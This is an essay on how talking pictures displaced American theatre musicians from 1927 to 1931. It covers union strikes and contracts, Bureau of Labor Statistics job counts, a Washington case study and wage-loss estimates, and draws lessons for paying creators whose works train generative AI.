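# Theatre musicians and the talkies: what cushioned their displacement, and what it implies for paying creators in the age of generative AI

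## Music in silent cinemas and the arrival of recorded sound

Until the late 1920s, films had no recorded sound, and cinemas hired musicians to accompany them. Between 1927 and 1931, recorded sound replaced live accompaniment across the United States, and about half of the country's theatre musicians lost their jobs. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), spent the next two decades trying to win back work or money for them through strikes, hiring quotas, advertising, lawsuits, a refusal to make records and, finally, a royalty on each record sold. The federal government gave some of the musicians relief jobs. Writers, actors, illustrators and musicians now ask for several of the same measures in response to generative AI, and the earlier episode is useful to them because its results are known.

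### Who played in the silent cinemas

Before film, theatre music was a small trade. In *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the musicians' union, Leiter (1953) estimated that there were about 1,000 American theatres and that some 200 orchestras of about eight players each did most of the work in them. Theatre jobs were the steadiest and most sought-after in the profession. Other players pieced together a living from dances, parades, picnics and funerals, and many had a second trade.

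Films of more than one reel appeared in 1909, and builders put up picture houses all over the country during the next decade. The owners wanted music in them, partly because silent pictures were monotonous without it, and for a time there were not enough organists. By 1926, on Leiter's figures, 22,000 players worked in theatre pits, roughly ten times as many as before cinema. So cinema had created most of the jobs that recorded sound destroyed, and those jobs were less than twenty years old.

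Live music varied enormously between cinemas. The grandest big city houses had orchestras of more than a hundred, but most cinemas had far fewer musicians. Haughton (1917), in *Movies Discard Ragtime for Symphonic Music*, described the change in the big houses, which had begun with a piano and a drum and now offered organs and orchestras. In a 1922 trade survey reported in *Going to the Movies*, a history of American film exhibition between 1915 and 1928, 29 per cent of the theatres that answered had some kind of orchestra, 46 per cent had an organ and 25 per cent had only a piano. A further 15 per cent of those surveyed left the question blank, probably because they had no live music. Nearly two-thirds of the orchestras had five players or fewer, and fewer than 2 per cent of theatres had more than ten. If each orchestra is counted at the middle of its size band, about seven in ten cinema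 musicians played in an orchestra, most of them in groups of ten or fewer, and the rest played the organ or piano alone.

Musicians' pay also varied. A 1915 budget for a 300-seat theatre allowed $15 a week for the pianist. A budget in a 1928 trade yearbook allowed $40 for the organist in a 1,000-seat theatre, and players in the larger city orchestras averaged about $60.

The work took more skill than those wages suggest. In 1922 the average cinema changed its programme three or four times a week. Distributors sent out cue sheets, which listed scenes with suggested music and timings, but these often got lost. Abraham Lass, who played at the Eagle Theater in Brooklyn from 1923 to 1926, rarely saw one and improvised as each scene appeared. When a cinema in Fresno, California, asked its customers in 1924 what they liked about it, 28 per cent named the music and 10 per cent the pictures. In a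 1928 survey of 600 people, two-fifths of them college students, the figures were 43 per cent for music and 17 per cent for pictures. These answers show that people wanted music with their films, but they are weaker evidence that people wanted a musician in the room, since nobody had yet offered them a good recording as an alternative.

Machines had been taking some work at the low end of the theatre musicians' trade for years before the talkies, though they were poor substitutes for live players. From 1910 to 1928, manufacturers built between 8,000 and 12,000 photoplayers, which were mechanical pianos with organ pipes and sound effects attached. Small theatres liked them because almost anyone could operate one.

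### The union and its locals

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) was formed in 1896, when musicians' unions from two dozen towns and cities joined the American Federation of Labor, the main alliance of American trade unions. Musicians had long argued over whether they were workers at all. Each AFM member belonged to both a city branch, called a local, and the national body. The local drew up the price list for its city and bargained with theatre owners there. The national body dealt with touring bands, kept a list of employers that members were forbidden to play for, and enforced a rule that let members look for work in another local's territory. Theatre musicians also paid 2 per cent of their wages into a national strike-benefit fund.

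By 1925 the union had almost complete control of professional playing, and much of that strength came from theatre players. Leiter calls them nearly a fifth of the membership, although the share appears closer to 15 per cent from his own figures of 22,000 theatre players in 1926 and a peak of 146,326 members in 1929. They were more important to the union than their share of the membership would indicate, because they worked every week and most other members did not.

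A theatre could dismiss its second violinist without selling fewer tickets, whereas a factory that lays off a tenth of its workers usually produces less. Theatre owners therefore had a constant incentive to cut players, which shaped much of what the union did later. Locals bargained over how many musicians a theatre had to hire as well as how much each one earned. TIME's *Music* (1929) reported that locals set the size of a theatre's orchestra by the size and type of the house. These minimum-orchestra rules protected the number of jobs but not the individual musicians, because the AFM had no seniority system and an owner could replace any player with a better one.

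Each of these contracts covered one city and had its own expiry date. This suited a trade in which theatres competed with others in the same city, but it served the union less well once a recording made in one studio could play in every city at once.

### Vitaphone, Movietone and the owner's sum

Warner Brothers showed its Vitaphone system to New York audiences in August 1926. Vitaphone played a phonograph disc in step with the projector. Fox's Movietone, first demonstrated publicly in 1927, recorded the sound on the film strip itself, so picture and sound could not drift apart. Neither system was the first of its kind. *Virtual Broadway, Virtual Orchestra*, a history of the early systems, dates the showing of sound films to several years before 1927. It calls Vitaphone "the virtual orchestra", a name that reflects why musicians had more to fear from the system than actors did. *Don Juan*,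 the first Vitaphone feature, had no spoken dialogue, but its recorded orchestral score was enough to replace the musicians in the pit.

Sound equipment spread slowly at first and then very fast. In August 1927 American theatres had 140 sound machines. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of the changeover, reports 157 equipped theatres at the start of 1928 and 1,046 a year later; another count for January 1929 gives 1,300. The Film Daily (1928), a trade paper, reported that representatives of Western Electric, the leading supplier, expected 3,000 theatres to have sound by January 1930. The number in early 1930 was 8,860, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *On This Day in History, March 2* (2012). By January 1931 it was 13,128 out of 21,993, or about 60 per cent.

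Large theatres, the ones with real orchestras, were the first to install sound equipment. Exhibitors Herald and Moving Picture World (1928) reported that 903 theatres had Western Electric equipment at the start of December 1928. They had 1,457,494 seats in total, or about 1,600 each, compared with an average of 507 per cinema in 1922. If that average had changed little by 1928, the equipped theatres made up fewer than one in twenty theatres but held about one in seven seats.

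Their owners had a simple sum to do. Leiter takes a modest orchestra of 15 players at an average of $60 a week:

15 × $60 = $900 a week, or $46,800 a year.

Sound equipment for a house of 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost between $13,500 and $15,000. At the higher price, saving the orchestra's weekly wages of $900 paid for it in just under 17 weeks. Similar figures were public by May 1929, when TIME printed the same wage bill and a top equipment price of $15,500, which adds about half a week. The calculation omits the conductor's salary, which would shorten the payback period, and running costs, which would lengthen it. The largest new running cost was probably labour in the projection booth, where union houses now needed two licensed operators instead of one operator and a boy. Adding a second operator at $85 a week, a New York wage, extends the period to about 18 weeks. No plausible correction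 changes the conclusion that sound quickly paid for itself in a house of this size. An owner who installed it at New Year and could dismiss the orchestra recovered the cost by early May, and then saved more than $40,000 a year.

But few theatres had 15 players, and those with fewer musicians had less in wages to save. Equipment for a house of around 1,000 seats cost $9,000. Replacing a five-piece band at $60 a week each would recover that in 30 weeks, but replacing one organist at $40 a week would take 225 weeks, more than four years. Small cinemas were precarious businesses, so such a slow return gave them little reason to buy. In 1930 a cheaper set from the Radio Corporation of America brought the price for small theatres down to as little as $2,500, which the organist's wages would cover in a little over a year.

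Small theatres bought sound anyway, mostly for other reasons. The Brooklyn Eagle recounts that by February 1930 theatres without it could hardly find enough silent films to fill a programme. Audiences also clearly preferred sound. Fox's general manager said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before. He was selling sound films at the time, but *Exhibition*, a study of cinema-going in these years, also treats the public's choices as one cause of the change. This was worse news for the musicians than the 17 weeks. If cost had been the only reason, an organist in a small theatre could at least have offered to play for less. But the owner was buying talking pictures and the music came with them, so even an offer to play for half pay might not have saved the job.

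### Weber and Petrillo

The two men who led the AFM in this period disagreed about what it was facing. Joseph Weber, a clarinettist who had come from Austria-Hungary at fourteen, was president from 1900 to 1940, except for one year. He was cautious and preferred negotiating to striking. In Leiter's unkind summary, Weber did not know what to do about sound films at first, so he did nothing and hoped the public would tire of them. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes his assurance to members that cinemas would return to "the human element" in about a year. Even after he lost that hope, Weber held that a union that opposed progress would only make itself useless.

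James Caesar Petrillo ran the Chicago local from 1922 and succeeded Weber as national president in 1940. He was the son of a sewer digger and had spent nine years at school without getting past the fourth grade. He played the trumpet badly but was very good at union politics, which could be dangerous in Chicago. Someone put a bomb on his porch in 1924.

As early as 1929, Petrillo argued that musicians were making the device that replaced them, and that this gave them a right to protect themselves that other displaced workers might lack. Most workers who lose their jobs to a machine, such as the weavers displaced by the power loom, had no hand in building it, but a recording cannot exist until musicians play. The union adopted this argument officially only under his leadership. Musicians could also protect themselves by refusing to record, as the whole union did in its recording ban of 1942–44.

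Some locals, St. Louis above all, wanted to stop recording for films at once, but the conventions of 1928 and 1929 refused. Weber opposed stopping because he expected the studios to offer the players they needed a guaranteed annual salary to leave the union, and he expected many to accept. The studios needed very few. Leiter puts the new recording jobs at about 200, paying around $500 a week, while TIME gave 150 to 175 players a week at $350 to $600. There were 22,000 players in the pits, so 200 jobs meant about one recording musician for every 110 theatre musicians. Petrillo argued that the musician who records destroys himself, but the players recording in Hollywood were earning more than ever, and an organist in Toledo who had never made a soundtrack could not prevent one by refusing to. His argument was true of musicians as a group but of almost none of them individually, so refusing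 to record would work only if the union could make the 200 act for the 22,000. Petrillo thought it could, but Weber, who knew what the studios could pay, doubted it.

Generative AI puts creators in the same two positions as the studio players and the organist, because of how developers build it. A generative model is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers train it on a huge stock of existing works, such as songs, photographs or pages of text. The model predicts a missing part of each work, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the model can produce new works of the same general kind. Like the studio players, the people who made the existing works helped to build the technology, though often without attending a session or signing anything. Others may lose commissions to it without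 having contributed anything, as the organist lost work to recorded sound, and some people will be in both positions. A payment for training reaches those whose work was used, but it may not reach those who have lost work. The musicians' history offers a way to check this for each remedy, by comparing the people who were paid with the people who lost work.

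## What happened to the musicians who lost their jobs

The best count of the theatre musicians who lost work comes from the 2 per cent tax they paid into the AFM's strike-benefit fund. The union's treasurer recorded how many paid it, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published the totals in August 1931. In the fiscal year 1928–29, 19,780 theatre musicians paid the tax. The number fell to 13,860 the next year and to 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau put the loss over the two years at 9,885 jobs, though its figures subtract to 9,985; either way, about half the jobs were gone. The New York local's figures show a similar fall, from 3,200 theatre musicians at work in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931, or 53 per cent.

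The union's tax receipts are better evidence than most numbers from this period. A union president talking to reporters could round up, but a treasurer who reported ten thousand missing taxpayers was also reporting a shortfall in the fund. However, the receipts leave out musicians who never joined the union, and some players who still had work may have stopped paying the tax as times got harder.

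### Why other counts are higher

Leiter puts the number of theatre players at 22,000 in 1926, two years before the Bureau's series begins. *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, a summary by New York's Local 802 AFM of work by the historian Robin Kelley, gives the same number. If that figure is right, about 2,200 jobs had already gone by 1928–29, and about 12,200, or 55 per cent, were lost between 1926 and 1931.

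Some musicians lost their jobs early. In November 1928 Variety (1928), the entertainment trade paper, listed 19 Loew's cinemas in and around New York that had dropped their musicians and organists, and reported that most of these players were still out of work. Some of them had probably paid the tax earlier in the same fiscal year, in which case the total for 1928–29 includes them among the employed.

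Weber put the number of jobless musicians at 10,000 when the AFM began its newspaper advertisements in late 1929, according to Time's *Weber v. Robots*. The tax records, even with the early losses added, show about 8,100 by 1929–30. Weber's figure was either somewhat high or included people the tax missed.

Later union histories give much higher figures for job losses. The AFM's own account puts the number of theatre musicians who lost their jobs at about 22,000, and a short history on World Radio History's *International Musician* page puts it at 20,000 within two years of the first talkie in 1927. Both figures are close to the size of the whole theatre workforce, but nearly 10,000 of those musicians were still paying tax on theatre wages in 1930–31.

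Press reports exaggerated the job losses even more. *Talking Films*, a news-agency report of September 1928, forecast that sound would soon put 50,000 more American musicians out of work, more than twice as many as had ever played in theatres. *Talkie Victims*, published in the Auckland Star in June 1930, described a meeting of representatives of 140,000 musicians, most of whom had supposedly lost their work to sound films. But 140,000 was roughly the membership of the whole union, and about six in seven members had never depended on theatres.

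The official count may also be too low. Leiter writes that musicians had at one time worked in 4,000 cinemas, presumably under union contracts, but the country had almost 22,000 cinemas in 1931. Most cinemas in the 1922 trade survey had live music of some kind. Many small-town cinema pianists must therefore have been outside the union, and nobody counted them when they left.

### Washington, D.C., where the Depression was mild

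The tax records cannot separate the effect of sound from that of the Depression, which began partway through the years they cover. Sound is the likelier cause of the early losses, because theatres were dismissing musicians while their business grew. According to the New York local's figures, cinema attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. By 1931 attendance was falling, and managers who needed to save money were dropping vaudeville, the live variety acts that many cinemas offered alongside the film. The musicians who accompanied the acts lost their jobs too, and sound was at most an indirect cause of those losses.

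To isolate the effect of sound, the Bureau studied a single city and published the results in November 1931. It chose Washington because it believed that the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size, and because every cinema there had already installed sound. Washington had 38 cinemas for white audiences and 12 for Black audiences. Leaving out two that opened only twice a week, the regular jobs for musicians changed as follows:

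| Type of cinema | Cinemas | Average seats | Musicians before | Musicians after | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, downtown, with stage shows | 3 | 2,680 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| White, downtown, large, films only | 5 | 1,475 | 58 | 8 | 50 |
| White, downtown, small, films only | 5 | 296 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| White, neighbourhood, large | 11 | 1,016 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| White, neighbourhood, small | 12 | 421 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
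| Black, large | 5 | 835 | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Black, small | 7 | 302 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 48 | | 193 | 72 | 121 |

The white cinemas also dismissed eight relief players. They made their cuts all at once in October 1930, when a new contract between the union local and the theatre owners took effect.

The musicians who kept their jobs mostly had something other than the film to play for. Of the 72 who remained, 61 worked in the three theatres with stage shows, where the orchestra accompanied vaudeville and sometimes gave a concert. In August the Bureau had written that no musicians in theatres of this kind had lost their jobs to sound. Its Washington figures contradict this, since even these three theatres cut more than a fifth of their players.

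Washington lost 63 per cent of its regular theatre jobs, a larger share than the country as a whole, although its economy was in better shape. The spread of sound can explain the difference, since every Washington cinema had it, while about 40 per cent of cinemas nationally still did not. This is good evidence that sound alone could cause most of the job losses. But Washington is only one city, and by October 1930 the Depression was a year old, so cinema owners may have had other reasons to cut costs.

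Washington's cinemas for Black audiences cut 21 of their 23 musicians, or 91 per cent. The two who stayed were organists earning $37.50 a week, about half of what organists earned in the large white cinemas. None of the musicians in these cinemas belonged to a union, so they paid no union tax. If the same was true in other cities, the national count of 9,885 leaves out much of the loss among Black players. The Bureau later traced what happened to Washington's white musicians, but it did not trace these 21.

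### A year after the dismissals

It was not obvious whom to trace. Some cinemas had dismissed a whole orchestra and then filled the few remaining places with players from other cinemas. Some hotels and restaurants had sacked their own musicians in order to hire better ones out of the theatres. The Bureau and the union local settled on a simple rule: anyone whom a cinema left without a job after October 1930 was a "technological casualty", whether or not another musician had taken the place. There were 101 of them, and about a year later their situation was this:

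| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by a husband, wife or child | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

About one in nine had found full-time work as musicians in the city. Most of these 11 played in hotels and restaurants, and some had probably replaced other musicians, so the profession as a whole gained fewer than 11 jobs. Some of the 20 who left had jobs waiting elsewhere, but the Bureau did not establish how many.

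Other music work in the city was scarce. The union local had 748 members there, and 443 of them regarded music as their main source of income. Only 210 of those 443 had permanent or temporary playing jobs. The others were out of work or got by on teaching and occasional engagements.

A Bureau investigator visited about 50 of the displaced musicians at home and wrote up 17 cases. One, a widow with two children at school, had earned $42.50 a week as an organist. She took a job in a department store at $16, then moved to a clothing store where she averaged about $25, and did not expect to make a living from music again. Another organist, who had earned $62 a week, became chief usher at $10 and made another $15 by handling the theatre's advertising. He and his wife gave up their apartment and moved in with her mother. By the time of the visit he was assistant manager of a different cinema at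 $40, and his wife was selling tickets for $9.50. A man who had lost a $75-a-week job was teaching at a college for $40 a month, eight months of the year, and giving private lessons that brought in less than $20 a week. Averaged over the year, he earned at most about $26 a week, about a third of his old wage. He was trying to return to his earlier trade as a machinist.

A few musicians were better off, including two who had started on a second occupation before the theatres dismissed them. One, a pianist, had been running an advertising business on the side, and it grew by more than half once he could give it his full attention. The other had been studying law and was working as a lawyer within a week. A man of 56 who knew no other trade had a harder time, and was living on savings that he thought might not last the winter. Another man, who had played in the opera at Petrograd and then for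 11 years in one Washington theatre, had put $5,000 into a music store. The store was doing badly, and he was living off the capital. The investigator found only two or three households in real want, but most of the musicians visited were unhappy with their new work and hoped to return to music.

### The people who gained

Sound films created jobs for projectionists. Their union, which also covered stagehands and studio mechanics, grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. Representatives of the five large cinema chains claimed to the Bureau that theatres had hired more new projectionists than the 10,000 or so musicians they had lost.

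The Washington figures make the claim hard to believe. Before sound, the 36 white cinemas in the survey employed 103 people as projectionists, 69 of them licensed and 34 assistants. Afterwards they employed 107 licensed projectionists and no assistants. Nearly all of the increase in licensed projectionists came from promoting the assistants, whose pay rose from about $15 a week to between $40 and $85. Multiplying the staff numbers by average wages gives an increase in the projectionists' total pay of roughly $2,500 a week. The same cinemas cut 100 regular musicians, who would have earned $7,500 a week in total at $75 each, the lower end of the city's usual range. Pianists in small cinemas earned less than that, so the real saving was probably smaller, but it was still much larger than the increase in projectionists' pay.

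The two unions had agreed to help each other in strikes, but they had no arrangement for moving musicians into projection work. Assistants were already working in the booth when the better jobs appeared. Projectionists prospered, but few places opened to outsiders. In Washington, 38 of the projectionists with permanent jobs also held another regular job, 18 of them with the government.

Studio players gained the most per person, but there were very few of them. Leiter estimated that there were about 200 new recording jobs. A union advertisement of June 1930, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, put the number at 300 musicians in Hollywood, and the Auckland Star put it at 400 in Hollywood and New York together. The work required exceptional players, and almost all of it was in two cities. Hundreds of theatre musicians travelled to Los Angeles anyway. Most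 found no work, and some had to borrow the fare home. Weber then let the Los Angeles local deny film work to members who transferred from other cities. This spared musicians a useless journey, but it also meant that the union was reserving the new jobs for those who already lived there.

Radio was the other hope. Weber estimated that 500 to 600 musicians across the country were making a living from it in 1931. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in all of 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. The 1931 figure works out at $4,416 a month, enough for about 13 musicians at the $80 a week that the big downtown cinemas paid. But the station divided the money among many more players. In four weeks of April 1931 it used 81 musicians, who averaged $63 each, or less than $16 a week. Sponsors hired players programme by programme, and the Bureau could not tell how many of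 the 81 had been out of work. Some musicians in the city had more than one playing job, which left fewer jobs for others.

Even the best theatre players faced heavy competition for jobs in symphony orchestras. In 1926 orchestra managers had struggled to tempt good musicians out of the theatres, but by 1929, according to Leiter, there were 20 applicants for each vacancy.

### The theatres and the union up to 1950

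The theatre jobs never came back. Leiter puts theatre employment at 4,100 in 1934 and 4,085 in 1950, about a fifth of the 1926 figure. The 1950 total overstates the work left for cinema musicians, because it includes 1,471 people playing for plays and musicals, 808 for opera and ballet and 171 for burlesque. Another 1,617 played for vaudeville and stage shows. Only 18 were organists, although nearly half of the cinemas that answered the 1922 survey had an organ at the time.

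Most of this work was also irregular. Of the 9,635 cinemas with at least 500 seats in 1950, 458 employed musicians, and only 57 employed them all year round. The 4,085 theatre musicians earned $7.1 million in total, or about $1,730 each. A steady job at $50 a week had paid $2,600 a year in 1929, before two decades of inflation.

The AFM itself had regained most of its former strength by 1940. Its membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934. That loss of about 45,000 is more than four times the Bureau's count of lost theatre jobs, so the Depression and the trade's other troubles must account for much of it. Membership then rose, slowly at first and later very quickly. The end of Prohibition in 1933 helped, because bars, cafés and night clubs could sell alcohol again and hired bands. Federal relief jobs also supported some musicians later in the decade.

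None of this shows that the displaced musicians recovered. A night club dance band in 1938 may have had no former theatre players, and union members did not necessarily make a full-time living from music. In Washington in 1931, two-fifths of them had another main occupation. No one appears to have followed a large group of theatre musicians beyond the first year, so the long-run evidence covers only jobs and union membership, and the evidence about individual musicians is limited to the 101 in Washington.

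### Actors, television and radio

Sound also disrupted the careers of film actors. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, studied nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940 and estimated the risk that a working actor's career would end. The risk in the silent years was between 50% and 70% of the risk during the changeover to sound, and once sound was established it was about 90%. Minor actors suffered as well as stars. Yet Hanssen also calculates that the number of actors in feature films rose substantially. Each new film still needed a cast, whereas its music now needed one orchestra in a studio instead of one in every large cinema. Because the study compares periods, it cannot fully separate the effects of sound from those of the Depression.

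Television offers a cleaner test, because it reached different places at different times. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used census records from 1940 to 1970 for actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. Early stations had to film live and close to their transmitters, so each new station gave some local performers a far larger audience. The method compares changes over time:

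effect of television = change in places that got a station − change in places that did not.

This comparison could mislead if stations went to places where entertainers' prospects were already changing. But in 1948 the government froze new licences for four years after finding an error in its model of signal interference, and many places next in line for a station had to wait. Entertainers there saw no comparable change, which suggests that television caused the change elsewhere.

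A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who were among the best-paid 1 per cent of Americans, from about 4 to 8 per cent. The number in the middle of the pay range shrank, and total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent where people could receive a television signal. That 13 per cent is imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than 20. After videotape arrived in 1956, stations could show recordings made elsewhere, and by 1970 the increase in top earners had disappeared. Koenig gives the example of Korla Pandit, an organist who was a favourite on Los Angeles television in the early years and was reportedly teaching piano by the 1960s.

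The Hollywood studio players resemble the television stars, and the theatre musicians resemble the entertainers in the middle, but the theatre musicians' percentage loss was about four times as large. Television competed with a night out, while recorded sound replaced the musicians inside a business that kept running.

Radio shows that a machine can bring music to more people without reducing the number of musicians. In *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star*, Mauri compared 3,063 American counties using the 1920 and 1930 censuses. The 1930 census asked whether households had a radio. Households may have bought radios for reasons connected with the local music trade, so directly comparing radio ownership with the number of musicians would be unreliable. Mauri instead used differences in soil and terrain, which affect how far an AM signal travels but should not otherwise affect musicians.

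Nationally, radio had no statistically detectable effect on musicians' share of the population. It reduced that share in counties that were more than 80 per cent urban and increased it in counties that were 30 to 40 per cent urban. The estimates imply that in a county that was 90 per cent urban, an extra ten people in every hundred with a radio at home lowered the share by about 5 per cent of the national average. In a county that was half urban, the same increase raised it by about half as much. Mauri's explanation is that city people already had plenty of live music and used radio as a cheap replacement, while people elsewhere acquired a taste for professional music and went out to hear more of it.

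Cinemas were more like the cities. They already offered live accompaniment across the country by 1926, and audiences heard recorded scores in the same rooms where orchestras used to play. Sound film may have given some people a taste for orchestral music, but they could not hear a live orchestra at the cinema.

### The annual wage loss

The count of lost jobs can be turned into a sum of money, against which any payment to the musicians can be measured. Leiter reports that slightly more than 19,000 theatre musicians were earning almost $1,000,000 a week between them in 1929, and that a year later fewer than 14,000 were earning less than $700,000. Both pairs of figures give an average of about $50 a week. So does dividing the $300,000 fall in weekly pay by the 5,920 jobs lost that year, which suggests that the lost jobs were not unusually cheap ones. The annual wage loss is then:

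9,885 jobs × $50 × 52 weeks = $25.7 million, or about $26 million a year.

This figure is too high if many of the jobs did not last all year. Some theatres used fewer players in summer, as the three Washington houses with stage shows did, and at 40 paid weeks the figure drops to about $20 million. It also does not account for whatever the musicians earned afterwards, such as the $25 a week from the clothing store. And it counts every lost job as caused by sound, although the Depression would have closed some theatres and cut some wages anyway.

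The estimated loss is too low if the count of musicians is too low. Starting from 22,000 musicians in 1926 raises it to about $32 million, which still excludes non-union musicians. Theatres also kept cutting jobs after the Bureau stopped counting. By 1934 they employed about 17,900 fewer musicians than in 1926, a loss of $47 million a year at the same wage, though the Depression accounted for a larger share of the loss by then.

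A reasonable middle estimate for the losses of 1928 to 1931 is $26 million a year in wages. Studio wages offset part of this, but they went to different musicians. If 200 studio players earned $500 a week all year, their wages came to $5.2 million, a fifth of the annual loss, shared among one-fiftieth as many people. Because the loss recurred every year, a single payment of $26 million divided among all the displaced musicians would have replaced only one year's wages, and many of them had expected to play in theatres until they retired.

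## Strikes, minimum orchestras and radio job quotas

The AFM's locals first tried to keep theatre musicians employed through their contracts with theatre owners. In 1927 a local could still enforce a minimum-orchestra rule by threatening to strike.

### St. Louis, 1927–30

By the autumn of 1927, the orchestra at the Grand Central, a St. Louis cinema run by the Skouras brothers, had drawn full salaries for seven weeks in which Vitaphone discs replaced it. *Musicians vs. the Talkies* credits this pay to two successful strikes. *Labor Troubles*, a film-history chapter on the unions and the talkies, describes it as a precedent that the players cited when they asked for wages during later Vitaphone runs.

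In February 1928, during the dispute, someone bombed a cinema in East St. Louis that musicians were picketing, and the police blamed labour activists. The union called off its strike in March, after the Skouras brothers agreed to stop dismissing whole orchestras. The Grand Central was by then showing only Vitaphone features, yet it kept seven musicians on a full week's pay to play for two or three minutes between films. By another account, they played for about ninety seconds a show.

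That September the owners of 27 St. Louis cinemas agreed to employ 15 more musicians than a year earlier, at $53 a week. Variety's *Bards Beating W. C. Circuit in Court* (1928) quoted the union local's business agent, who considered the agreement a victory. According to *Labor Troubles*, the musicians had accepted a pay cut of $13 a week and settled for five musicians per theatre, presumably as a minimum, since two of the larger theatres were to have 25 and 30. If both accounts describe the same contract, the old wage was $66, and the musicians gave up about a fifth of their pay to keep the jobs.

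The contract lasted only one year, so the local had to win the jobs again each autumn. In September 1930 it asked one theatre to enlarge its orchestra from 12 players to 20. The owners refused, and two companies dismissed their musicians almost three weeks before the contracts ended. The settlement that November provided work for 100 musicians, with thirty weeks guaranteed (*Hundred Musicians Get Work As St. Louis Strike Is Ended*, Exhibitors Herald-World, 1930). Half of them were to play at the Ambassador and the Fox, which were bringing back stage shows. The Missouri, which was to have had 30 musicians in 1928, now had two. As in Washington, large orchestras survived where there were live acts to accompany.

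### Chicago, 1928

Petrillo's Chicago local asked for more than St. Louis had. Its contract with 62 neighbourhood cinemas expired on 2 September 1928, and Variety's *Musicians Open Key Fight on Talkers in Chi* (1928) reported the terms it wanted next. Each cinema would have to hire four musicians, or six if it had sound equipment. A dismissed player would get four weeks' notice instead of two, and $2 for every day he had worked, on top of his salary. Jack Miller, the president of the exhibitors' association, refused to discuss the dismissal payment, which he called "so silly".

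The higher minimum for cinemas with sound would have removed the financial reason for dismissing an orchestra. Six players at $60 a week each cost $18,720 a year, about twice the price of sound equipment for a 1,000-seat theatre. Owners who could afford the equipment said at a meeting that they would keep their organists but had no use for orchestras. Others planned to dismiss all their musicians and use machines that played music without matching it to the film.

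Two cinema chains, and two trust companies that were running other cinemas, went to court before the contract expired. On Saturday, the day before it expired, Judge James Wilkerson of the federal district court issued four temporary injunctions. They barred the union's officers from calling or threatening a strike or demanding six musicians per cinema, and barred the players from leaving their jobs. Clarence Darrow, one of the union's lawyers, replied that no law could make musicians work on Monday under a contract that had ended on Sunday, and that they could leave on their own initiative if the union did not order them out. Petrillo told members that no contract was in force, and they left. Variety counted 750 musicians out and about 200 theatres affected. All the neighbourhood cinemas in the dispute stayed open, some with mechanical music and the rest with none.

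The walkout lasted three or four days. Leiter, who misdates it to 1927, writes that the union gained its demands. That is plausible, because many small cinemas had no sound equipment yet and could not show silent films without music for a whole season. But the gains did not last. Chicago's theatres employed about 2,000 musicians before sound, and only 125 of those jobs remained by the mid-1930s.

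Chicago's Black musicians had their own union local, number 208, which won less than the white local. Its members walked out of four cinemas at the same time as the white musicians and were still out two weeks later, when the white local's dispute was over. The four cinemas ran without music during the walkout. Under the temporary settlement described in Variety's *More Labor Jams Ironed Out* (1928), one cinema took 14 players and the other three hired only organists.

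### Why strikes stopped working

Before sound films, a musicians' strike hurt a theatre's shows because the owner had no substitute for the orchestra. Nelson Evening Mail's *Musicians' Strike* (1926), a cable report printed in New Zealand, described 3,000 Chicago theatre musicians on strike for higher wages and 400 theatres without music. The 3,000 is probably too high, given Leiter's figure of 2,000 for the city. Once a theatre had sound equipment, a strike cost its owner little and saved him the musicians' wages.

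Projectionists had much more bargaining power, because no cinema could open without them. Haessler (1927), in *Strike! Lockout! Victory!*, reported that Chicago's projectionists had struck that summer and won, even though other employers had locked them out in response. Musicians could sometimes count on their support. When musicians struck in Waterloo, Iowa, in September 1928, the projectionists walked out in sympathy, and the two sides settled after one cancelled show, according to The Film Daily (1928). In Chicago, however, Variety expected the projectionists to walk out only if the owners hired non-union musicians, and owners with sound equipment did not need replacement musicians.

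Strikes in other cities did not stop the dismissals. Players in Des Moines and Omaha asked for $90 a week instead of $60 to play on sound programmes. In Seattle the union wanted 15 musicians at a theatre managed by John Danz. He had offered eight, and he closed the theatre rather than agree. Someone later dynamited three of his theatres. In New York, officers of the union local met executives of the Loew's chain but could not reverse its dismissals, which Variety put at about 125 players.

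Some locals still got good terms for players whom the theatres wanted to keep. San Francisco's musicians won a six-day week in the neighbourhood cinemas and a pay rise of about 12 per cent in a two-year agreement. One Omaha theatre promised to employ at least 12 musicians and was employing 14. But by August 1928 the AFM had renegotiated about half of its 300 theatre contracts nationwide, and most of the new ones kept the old wage with a smaller orchestra. Weber said only about 350 jobs had gone. By the end of the year, as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work.

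By 1930 some managers regarded even a vaudeville orchestra as optional. Harvard Business Reports' *Chain Theaters, Incorporated* (1930) describes executives preparing for a possible strike at a 3,000-seat San Francisco theatre that offered films and live acts. One option was to dismiss the orchestra and show only films. In 1931 Weber admitted that musicians could no longer close a single theatre by refusing to work.

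### How much time the contracts gave

Contracts protected musicians for longer than strikes did. Many ran for several years, and an owner who had installed sound still had to pay the orchestra until the contract expired. For example, a three-year agreement bound Chicago's largest cinemas until 1929.

Whether musicians worked could depend on the exact dates in a contract. The Illinois Theatre, a Chicago playhouse, had agreed to employ 13 musicians until 1 September 1928, and to keep its orchestra all season if it opened the season with one. In late August the manager brought in a play that needed no music. He offered to pay the musicians anyway, but Petrillo insisted that they play. The musicians walked out, the stagehands followed, and the manager gave in the next day. If he had opened a week later, he could have started the season without an orchestra.

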